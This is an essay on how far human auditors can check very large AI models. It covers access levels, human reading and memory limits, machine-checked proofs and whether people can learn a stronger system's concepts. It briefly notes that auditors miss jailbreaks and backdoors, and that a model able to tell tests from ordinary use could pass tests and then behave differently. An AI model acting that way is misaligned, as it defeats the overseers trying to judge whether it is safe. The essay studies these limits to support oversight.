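# How far people can audit AI models too large for them to comprehend

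## How much larger a model is than what its auditor can take in

An AI audit is an investigation of whether an AI model has some property, such as a dangerous capability or a hidden objective. The model's overseer, or auditor, is the person or team who must judge whether it is fit for use. Developers audit their own models before release, and outside evaluators and government institutes also audit some of them. The largest models hold far more information than any of these people can read, remember or keep in mind at one time. Philosophers of mathematics, information theorists and complexity theorists have each studied parts of this problem. AI researchers have built methods for working within these limits, including machine-checked proofs, debates between AI systems and tools that describe a model's internal states in words. What these methods can achieve depends on the size of the mismatch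 and where it lies.

### Parameters and activations

In an ordinary computer program, a person has written each rule, and another person can read it and ask why it is there. Developers of a learned model specify the arithmetic, mostly multiplications and additions, but leave a very large number of values in it, called parameters, to be set by training. The training procedure runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with the next example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model with 8 billion parameters, about 32 gigabytes on disk, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 7 terabytes of text.

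A model's parameters stay fixed after training, while its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from an input to its output, depend on the input. A single unit might multiply its input by 2 and subtract 3. The 2 and the 3 are parameters, and the unit's activation is 7 when the input is 5 and 5 when the input is 4. A large language model chains billions of such steps, holds a list of thousands of activations at each point along the way, and ends with a probability for every possible next token.

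Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, accept that the code and parameters of an openly published model are a complete explanation of it, because together they fix its behaviour exactly. Suzuki and Wang do not count that explanation as interpretable, because people can neither memorise it nor read it to the end. The parameters are also hard to interpret because they carry no labels and the effect of each depends on a great many others. An auditor who finds that the four-hundred-millionth parameter is 0.0173 cannot tell from it whether the model will help someone break into a power station.

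### Black-box and white-box access

Many auditors never reach that problem because the developer does not show them the parameters. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output token. White-box access opens the whole system, so the auditor can read parameters and activations, compute gradients (which show how a small change in each number would change the output) and fine-tune the model (train it further on new data). Outside-the-box access covers information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

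Casper and colleagues argue that querying alone cannot give a general understanding of a model, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they have missed jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (behaviour that appears only when the input contains some trigger). They also can't tell from queries alone whether a harmless answer comes from the model or from a filter the developer has placed around it. And a developer who knows the tests in advance can correct the model's outputs on those tests without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures, and can fine-tune the model to find out whether it has a harmful capability that it doesn't normally show.

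Outside researchers often work with black-box access, while a developer's own teams may see everything, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). The exceptions are models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, whose developers publish at least some of the details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes third-party access to the internals of leading models as highly limited. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators usually get days rather than weeks with a model, and notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

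Developers could choose to lift these restrictions, and Charnock and colleagues think secure interfaces and safeguards used in other industries would deal with most of the security risk. An auditor with full access and unlimited time would still have to make sense of the model file itself.

### Reading the file

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

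In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed measurements from most of the past century and concluded that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. They count how many different actions a person could have chosen in a given time, ignoring variation that doesn't affect the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of typing, where the choice of key counts as information but small differences in how hard it is struck do not. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which is 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. People who study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded take in information at a similar rate while studying it, without moving their fingers much. One record holder took in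 the cube's position, which amounts to 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second.

At 10 bits per second, 8 trillion bits take 8 × 10¹¹ seconds, which is about 25,000 years without sleep.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to this estimate by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who hold that the limit applies to deliberate cognition but not to the unconscious control of movement, where most of a person's information processing happens. Auditing is deliberate cognition, so the objection barely changes the estimate for an auditor. The rate also varies with the material, which matters more, so the table applies several measured rates to the same file.

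| Task behind the rate | Bits per second | Time for 8 trillion bits | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | 52,000 years | Zheng and Meister |
| Typing English | 10 | 25,000 years | Zheng and Meister |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards | 17.7 | 14,000 years | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 | 5,600 to 9,100 years | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English, every letter counted at 7 bits | about 128 | 2,000 years | Suzuki and Wang |

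The last row comes from an appendix in which Suzuki and Wang assume an average reading speed of 238 words a minute and 4.6 characters a word. They calculate that a person reading day and night would take in about 4 billion bits a year. This overstates the information the reader receives, because it counts each letter at its full storage size of 7 bits when a letter carries perhaps one bit of information. Even at this rate, reading a model of 7 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 56 billion bits, would take 14 years. Suzuki and Wang call a model of that size extremely small by the standards of 2026. The top row is probably the fairest guide for parameters. Zheng and Meister point out that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters, because they rely on the redundancy of English, and a list of parameter values has no redundancy that a person has learned to use.

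A thousand people sharing the reading at 10 bits per second each would finish in 25 years, but each person would have read only a thousandth of the model. An evaluator with one 40-hour week could take in about 1.4 million bits, less than a five-millionth of the file.

### Remembering it

People also forget most of what passes before them. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much they keep. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Landauer reviewed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or heard words, music and nonsense syllables, then took sensitive tests minutes or days later. Many of the experiments compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, to remove the effect of good guessing. The amount remembered, divided by the time spent learning, came to nearly 2 bits per second for every kind of material,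 or somewhat more than a billion bits over a lifetime. Merkle considers the figure accurate to within a factor of ten, though it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, note that the estimate drew a detailed critique, to which Landauer replied.

The model's file is 8,000 times larger than Landauer's billion bits, but the comparison is not quite fair, because 8 bits of storage may hold less than 8 bits of learned information. Morris and colleagues measured how much a parameter holds. They trained language models on strings of random bits, which have no pattern to discover, so a model could lower its error only by memorising them. They measured memorisation by compression. If a random string takes 100 bits to write down, but only 30 when the trained model's predictions are used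 to encode it, the model holds 70 bits about that string. They added up these savings over ever larger sets of strings until the total stopped rising, and took that plateau as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no further data.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold up to 3.6 trillion bits. This is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues tabulate capacities only for models with about 80,000 to 7 million parameters, and the number of bits per parameter also depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same approach to small models that had to memorise random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Even that lower value would give 800 billion bits, which is 800 times Landauer's estimate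 for a lifetime and would take one person some 2,500 years to take in at 10 bits per second.

### Keeping enough of it in mind

An auditor reasoning about a model needs to hold several facts in mind at once, and the limit on that is even tighter. The psychologist George Miller suggested in the 1950s that people can hold about seven items at once; Nelson Cowan later reviewed the evidence and estimated about four. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* (Morra, Patella and Muscella, 2024) reports five experiments on why such estimates differ. In one test, people briefly see an array of coloured squares and say whether a square has changed. In the other, they respond to every relevant feature of a compound figure, and this test gave an estimate one unit higher. The paper concludes that both tests draw on the same capacity, but that people use one unit of it to carry out the procedure in the squares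 test, which leaves less for remembering the squares. Four or seven items is still far fewer than the thousands of activations at a single point in a model's computation.

These items are chunks, however, and a chunk can be large. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123. Its twelve digits take up four places for someone who recognises an emergency number, a fictional spy, the usual label of an introductory course and the start of counting. Someone who recognises none of them has to hold twelve separate digits. Larger chunks do not seem to take up more places. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which people recalled about three chunks when they could not rehearse silently, whether the chunks were single words or well-learned pairs.

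How much of a model an auditor can reason about therefore depends heavily on which concepts the auditor has. If a pattern in the activations corresponds to "the user is angry", the auditor can hold it in mind as one item. If training has produced a pattern that no person has a concept for, the auditor has to take it in piece by piece, and there are too many pieces to hold in mind at once. Learning a new concept may not take long once someone has found it and can teach it. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult's knowledge of English comes to about 12.5 million bits, nearly all of it the meanings of words, at roughly 300 bits a word. At 10 bits per second, a person would take in one word's meaning in half a minute. The estimate is deliberately rough, and it assumes that the learner already has the few hundred dimensions along which word meanings differ. A concept that needed a new dimension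 could take much longer to learn.

### The brain is not too small

A human brain still has more connections than a large model. Zheng and Meister put the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, at about 100 trillion, which is a hundred for every parameter of a trillion-parameter model. If the strength of each synapse can hold about 5 bits, the brain's total is some 50 terabytes, compared with one terabyte for the model's file.

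Zheng and Meister call this total a vast overestimate of what a brain stores, because it treats every combination of synaptic strengths as a workable brain. They calculate that a person who absorbed 10 bits every second for a hundred years, without sleeping, would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than 4 gigabytes. The genome adds less than one gigabyte. The total is about 10,000 times what these two sources could supply. A hundred years of intake at that rate is also less than 1/200 of the model's 8 trillion bits.

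An auditor is thus limited by how fast they can take in information, how few items they can hold in working memory, and their lack of concepts for much of what the model computes. A faster connection to the brain might not remove these limits. Zheng and Meister predict that a person with an electrode implant would still communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, because the slow stage is central thinking, which handles one task at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider lines of play one after another, though they would gain a great deal from weighing several at once.

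### Four things an auditor may want

These limits do not weigh equally on every audit, because people who ask to "understand" a model may be asking for quite different things:

- (a) to reproduce all of the model's behaviour;
- (b) to explain one output;
- (c) to settle one property over all inputs;
- (d) to check a claim that someone else supplies.

The figures above count most directly against (a). To predict every output from an understanding of the model, a person would need its whole content in some form, which is more than a human mind can hold. A computer can meet the same demand in minutes by copying the file, so reproducing a model's outputs has little to do with judging whether the model is safe.

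Demand (b) is to explain a single event, such as the model refusing a request or recommending a drug. Even one token of output takes about a trillion multiplications in a model that uses every parameter on each token, and a person doing one per second would need some 32,000 years to follow them. Any explanation that a person can use must leave out nearly all of this, and it is hard to choose what to leave out so that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what the model does and does not merely sound plausible. Suzuki and Wang point out that a complete explanation of the whole model must be at least as long, give or take a constant, as a complete explanation of its behaviour on any single input, and they prove a lower bound that applies to both.

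Safety questions often take the form of (c), for example, that a model never gives usable instructions for a nerve agent or that it contains no backdoor. No number of good outputs can prove such a claim, because a single bad one would refute it. If an auditor draws a million inputs at random from ordinary use and finds no failure, the usual statistical bound gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. A service with a billion requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day at that rate, and the bound does not apply to an attacker, who picks inputs to cause failures. Yet (c) can be far easier than (a). If the last line of a program replaces any number above 100 with 100, a reader can be certain that the output never exceeds 100 without reading the million lines before it. Whether an audit of (c) can succeed depends on whether a similarly short argument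 exists for the property.

Demand (d) shifts the work to another party. Finding the two prime factors of 1,022,117 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking the answer 1009 × 1013 takes one multiplication. The pair of factors is a certificate, an object that lets a simple procedure confirm a claim without redoing the work. Some claims about models have an obvious certificate. If a developer or a rival says that a certain prompt makes the model reveal private data, they can hand over the prompt and the auditor can run it. No single run can show that no such prompt exists, so whoever claims this must supply something else, such as a proof. The auditor must then decide how far to trust a proof that may itself be too long to read.

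## Proofs that no one can read through

Mathematicians were arguing about proofs too long to read decades before anyone audited an AI model. Philosophers call a proof surveyable if a person can read through it and grasp it as a whole. The requirement that proofs be surveyable goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, explains that Wittgenstein required people to be able to reproduce a proof and recognise that they had reproduced the same one, but did not require proofs to be short or easy. One of Wittgenstein's examples is a sum of large numbers in Bertrand Russell's logical notation, where each number becomes a very long row of similar symbols. A reader cannot tell by looking whether a row has the right length and has to count the symbols, so the proof relies on the arithmetic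 it was supposed to establish.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, 124 years after Francis Guthrie raised the question. They supposed that some map needs five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of well over a thousand small arrangements of regions and showed, with a great deal of checking by hand, that the map must contain at least one of them. A computer then confirmed, for each arrangement, that one can shrink the map at that place and turn any four-colouring of the smaller map into a four-colouring of the original. The smaller map must have a four-colouring, because the original was the smallest map without one. So the original has one too, which contradicts the assumption that it needs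 five colours.

The computer's part of the proof took more than a thousand hours, and no one could repeat it by hand. Appel and Haken reported that mathematicians who had not followed the work leading up to the proof were dismayed by it.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the proof of the four-colour theorem had brought a new kind of knowledge into mathematics. Nobody had surveyed the proof, that is, read it through and checked each step. Mathematicians believed the theorem because they believed that a computer had run its program correctly. Tymoczko imagined mathematicians on Mars who so admire a genius named Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. An appeal to a computer has the same form, and is more respectable only because engineering and physics provide good evidence that computers are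 reliable. Tymoczko concluded that people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, as they know the result of an experiment. Secco and Pereira, in *Proofs versus experiments*, connect this argument with Wittgenstein, because surveyability can be used to distinguish a proof from an experiment.

Some philosophers replied that ordinary proofs already rest on evidence of this sort. A mathematician who spends a month on a calculation trusts memory, notes and perhaps a colleague's arithmetic. Swart (1980) argued that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, meaning independent of experience, however people arrive at them. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. Later work suggests that the computer was not the least reliable part of the original proof. *The Four-Colour Theorem*, by Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin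 Thomas, gives a simpler proof with 633 arrangements. Appel and Haken had checked a huge part of their proof by hand. The new proof replaces that part with one written in a formal notation, which a computer can also check in a few minutes.

Tyler Burge gave a more ambitious reply in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). A mathematician halfway through a long proof relies on memory to keep the earlier results available, but memory is not a premise of the proof. Burge thinks reading a colleague's message or a computer's printout can play the same role. He argues that people have a default right to accept an intelligible statement presented to them as true, because such statements normally come from a rational being or from something a rational being built. They need no evidence about the source unless they have a reason for doubt. Someone can therefore depend on a computer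 and still know a theorem a priori.

The default right lapses when there is a reason for doubt. An auditor usually has one, because the developer benefits if the auditor accepts its claims. Removing that doubt requires evidence about particular programs and machines, and Tymoczko's description seems to fit that stage better.

Yehuda Rav was more interested in what a certificate leaves out than in whether it is trustworthy. In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), as Enayat describes it, Rav imagines a machine named PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any mathematical question. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop proving things and let the machine settle their conjectures. Rav thinks they would then lose most of mathematics, because a proof also contains methods, constructions and links to other problems. This is why mathematicians look for new proofs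 of theorems they already know are true.

### The referees of the Kepler proof

The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs, data and results. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of twelve referees. After several years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations and had no energy left. The journal published the paper in 2005 anyway.

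Hales had meanwhile begun a project to produce a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step down to the basic rules of logic. The team finished it in 2014. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says it took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. AI has since removed most of that labour. Hales notes that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September 2026, took 11 days and came to 13 million lines.

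### What people trust in a machine-checked proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consists of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 24 years to read it. Alpöge also generated a version in ordinary prose, more than 250,000 pages long, but decided not to publish it. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, though almost none of the work behind that verdict consisted of reading it.

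People did read the statement. In *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, pengowray points out that two of the 175,187 files contain the whole claim, which is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. A formal statement can go wrong in small ways. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This risk was lower for the Riemann hypothesis because its formal statement was older than the proof, and neither Alpöge nor Claude had any say in the wording. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported the statement more than a year earlier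 in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.

A statement also depends on the definitions of the words in it. Lean's main library, Mathlib, defines "zeta function". According to Hales, Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors. Other theorems need definitions that Mathlib lacks. Xena reports that the company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If they had left a group off the list, the statement would be false and no proof should exist.

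The code must also prove that exact statement. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code, Xena counted around 38 for which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. A proof can also be worthless because it assumes what it should prove. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that the Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

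That leaves the proof itself, which a small program called the kernel checks. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3, for example, is "natural number". A theorem is also a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. The kernel works out the expression's type by a fixed set of rules and compares it with the theorem. The result doesn't depend on where the expression came from, so nobody has to trust Claude or any of the software that helped to build the proof. Everyone who uses Lean tests the same kernel, whereas readers of Appel and Haken had to trust a program written for one theorem.

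The kernel can still have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Lean and nanoda, an independently written checker, both accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an expression, and the week-old copy of nanoda had an unrelated bug that let the same part through. Lean's developers published a fix within an hour of the report.

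Paulson (2026), discussing the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, and compared the extra checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura's partial answer is that a search with one of OpenAI's models soon found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, the searchers were looking for bugs, so this is evidence of what a second checker can catch, not that it has stopped false theorems in practice.

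Lean's developers have since proved theorems about the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it accepts only mathematics that has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of the subject. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not faults in the software that translates it into machine instructions and runs it. The developers also made a version in a second programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both. The verification is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent.

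The Riemann proof passed all of these checkers and several others. According to Sutherland's record, nanoda took less than half an hour. To pass, a false proof would have had to exploit matching faults in programs written by different people in different languages, and two of those programs have proofs of their own soundness. Tymoczko's point still holds, because people rely on hardware and on reports of what it did. But they now rely on far less, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the test.

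### A certificate without understanding

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted it. At ten seconds a line, a person could read this version in just over five working weeks. That alone does not make it surveyable, because a person can read a line of Lean without seeing why it is there. The edition that Sernau's group meant for readers is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines.

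Rubinstein has also been writing a guide to the proof with the help of AI. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Readers who want those proofs have to go back to the Lean code. Two days after the announcement, mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true, but they still lacked a complete account of why.

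The proof led to a usable method almost at once, though Rav would expect a proof of this kind to be of little use to mathematics. On 29 November the AI company Axiom Math published *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026), which extends the method to a wider family of functions. Its abstract gives the central idea in one sentence, which is to bound one determinant from above and from below, observe that the main terms agree, and apply a theorem of Landau to the remaining sum over primes. A proof that no one has read through can evidently still be a source of methods, at least for people who work with AI, but someone had to extract the idea from the code because the certificate did not supply it.

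A readable version of a computer-checked proof may not explain the proof that was checked, because the text and the code may contain different arguments. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that they do not correspond. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but a reader who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true is studying an argument that no computer has checked.

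People have both a machine-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture and an understanding of that proof. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d in many yes-or-no variables, with values between 0 and 1. If the value varies appreciably, some single variable must have a substantial influence on it. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum algorithm for a yes-or-no question on most inputs without looking up vastly more of the data, because it can keep looking up the most influential variable until the answer is nearly settled. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof, found with an internal Claude model, that some variable has influence of at least about 1/d⁶. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the proof: it has a Lean certificate, and experts have gone over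 it and understood it. Four of them had already written an exposition for others.

Aaronson had not yet understood the proof and was relying on testimony, much as Burge describes, but he understood the statement of the result well enough to correct a public mistake. A computer scientist had told a large audience that the result ended hopes of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones. Aaronson answered that it rules out only one kind of speed-up, which few experts had believed in, and does not affect the best-known quantum algorithms.

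People were slower to understand the results that OpenAI released in October. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the day after the release that people had understood almost none of the proofs. One of the proofs, which had a Lean certificate, settled the Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards that conjecture for years, said of the proof's text, "It feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics."

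A certificate alone could be enough for an auditor who only wants to check whether a model has one particular property, but an auditor who wants to know what else the model might do, or whether its successor will have the same fault, needs the kind of knowledge that Rav says proofs contain.

### Opacity and reliability

Scientists also rely on computations that have no proof attached. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, who wrote about computer simulations, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if, roughly, the person does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could not know them all. A large model's computation seems to be essentially opaque to people, since working through it by hand for a single output token would take thousands of years.

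Whether a proof is opaque depends on which of its elements count as relevant. The Riemann proof is opaque to everyone alive if every line counts, but an expert can know all the relevant elements if these are only the statement, the axioms and the kernel's rules. Opacity is also a poor guide to whether a result is trustworthy, because physicists accept data from detectors that no single member of the team fully understands.

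Juan Durán and Nico Formanek build on that last point in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). Their view, computational reliabilism, is that people may believe the results of an opaque simulation if the process behind them is reliable, meaning that it gives true results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against its specification and against measurements, checks that different models agree, the history of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

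This describes fairly well why people trust weather forecasts, and why they trusted Lean's kernel before anyone had verified a checker. But the kernel's history also shows a weakness in this view. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that using several checkers worked for many years, with very few serious bugs found. Then in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and many were discovered in a short time. The earlier good record had depended partly on who was looking for bugs. Similarly, a model's record with ordinary users is weak evidence of how it will respond to a determined attacker.

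It is also unclear which process a record is evidence about. A million harmless answers might count as evidence about the model in general, or only about the model with one set of instructions and one group of users, and the estimate of reliability depends on which. Someone must also be able to score the results. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, but an auditor may never learn whether a model's advice on an unfamiliar subject was sound. Finally, a weather simulation runs the same way whether or not anyone is testing it, but a model that can distinguish tests from ordinary use could perform very well in tests and then behave differently.

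### The missing statement

A proof would avoid these problems because it covers every case and does not depend on past behaviour. A checker needs an exact mathematical description of the model and a formal statement of what the model must never do. The model's code and parameters provide the description, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this model is safe".

To prove that a model never gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent, an auditor would need a formal definition of which outputs count as usable instructions. But whether a text is usable depends on the reader's training, equipment and prior knowledge, and two answers that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A list of forbidden sentences would be easy to formalise, but a paraphrase would get round it. A developer could instead train a second model to score texts for danger, and try to prove that no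 output of the first ever scores above some limit. That statement is formal, but its definitions include the second model's parameters. The auditor would have to understand the second model to know what the theorem means, and the proof was supposed to make that kind of task unnecessary. The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups are also long, but an expert can check each of them against a textbook.

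Mistakes in a safety claim are also harder to notice. The faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false, so anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and look for the reason. But if a definition of harm leaves out some kind of harm, the claim becomes weaker and easier to prove. The checker accepts the proof without flagging the omission.

AI cannot be counted on to do the translation either. A faithful translation into Lean requires resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and Bastounis and colleagues argue that this is in general harder than the halting problem. That problem is to predict whether any given program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it in all cases. Their result concerns the worst case, and experts did agree on a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis. But mathematical language is some of the most exact that people use, and words like "safe", "harmful"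 and "honest" are much vaguer.

Narrower claims can be stated formally, such as that a number in the output never exceeds a limit, or that small changes to an image never alter the label a network gives it. Researchers have proved some claims of this sort about neural networks. Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a strong prover, need an equally precise claim. Any such proof holds only for the exact parameters it mentions, so further training can invalidate it.

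Auditors could at least follow the order of events in the Riemann case, where people unconnected with the proof wrote and vetted the statement before the proof existed. If a developer writes its own definition of safety and then proves that its model meets it, the auditor has no such independent check on the definition, however many kernels accept the proof.

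## Whether people can acquire the concepts of a stronger system

Until someone can formally define "safe", an auditor has to understand something about the model itself. That could be difficult, because a model that outperforms people may use concepts that no person has. Philosophers disagree about whether people could always learn such concepts, and a few researchers have tried to teach people some of them.

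### What understanding requires

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2005), the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks propose a test for whether someone understands a theory or can only recite it. Scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. For example, someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. They don't need to track any of the more than 10²² molecules in a litre of air. Whether a theory passes the test depends partly on the skills of the people using it, so a theory may become intelligible to a later generation.

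In *Understanding as Representation Manipulability* (2013), the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that people understand a thing if they can modify their mental representation of it in small ways and draw useful conclusions from the result. For example, a mechanic who understands an engine can imagine it without its fan belt and work out what would fail. Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* (2019) adds that, roughly, one person understands a thing better than another if the first can generate more useful information about it from a short description in memory.

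By these standards, an adequate representation of an AI model would be short enough to hold in mind, and a person could alter it in imagination to work out what the model would do in a new situation. The parameter file is accurate but far too long, and a label such as "helpful assistant" predicts too little. An auditor can test whether someone has such a representation by asking for predictions before running the model.

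### Are some systems beyond people?

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that a mind can be cognitively closed to some part of the world, meaning that it cannot form the concepts needed to understand that part. A monkey, for example, cannot grasp what an electron is. McGinn thought people likewise cannot understand how brains produce consciousness, even though he considered the link entirely natural.

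Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly claims that no person could completely understand a fully accurate explanation of some of an advanced AI's decisions. One argument is that a human mind has a finite number of possible states and some possible minds have more, so a person cannot have a separate state of mind for each state of the larger one. Yampolskiy also describes a mortgage system that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred with their weights is accurate but of little use to anyone. One that mentions only the two most important facts is easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other 98 might have changed the decision.

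Both arguments work only if an explanation must be completely accurate. A physicist understands a gas without considering each arrangement of its molecules separately. In the mortgage case, someone might discover that the other 98 facts matter only when the top two nearly cancel out, which would be a short explanation with a known limit. Yampolskiy also suggests that a concept could be out of reach if it needed an IQ above 250, which no one has ever scored. But an IQ score ranks people against one another and doesn't measure which concepts a person can learn.

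The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything any being could explain. On this view, a superior mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with tools. A related argument goes back to Alan Turing, who pointed out that a person with paper, pencil and enough discipline can carry out any computation a computer can. In principle, then, a person could work through anything a model computes.

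The argument from pencil and paper does not account for how long the work takes. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson grants that only engineers may care whether a computation takes ten seconds or twenty, but argues that philosophers should care whether it takes ten seconds or far longer than the age of the universe. Many computations are possible in principle but not feasible, such as working out one token of a large model's output by hand. A person who did so would still fail de Regt and Dieks's test, because understanding is supposed to make such exact calculation unnecessary.

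Deutsch's own claim is about explanations, so this objection only partly refutes it. People might invent concepts that explain a trillion multiplications in a few sentences. But universality does not guarantee that such concepts exist for a given model, or that an auditor could learn them before the release date. McGinn's position has a gap too, because it gives no way to tell whether a concept is impossible for people to learn or just hasn't been learned yet.

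### Knowledge that nobody can write as rules

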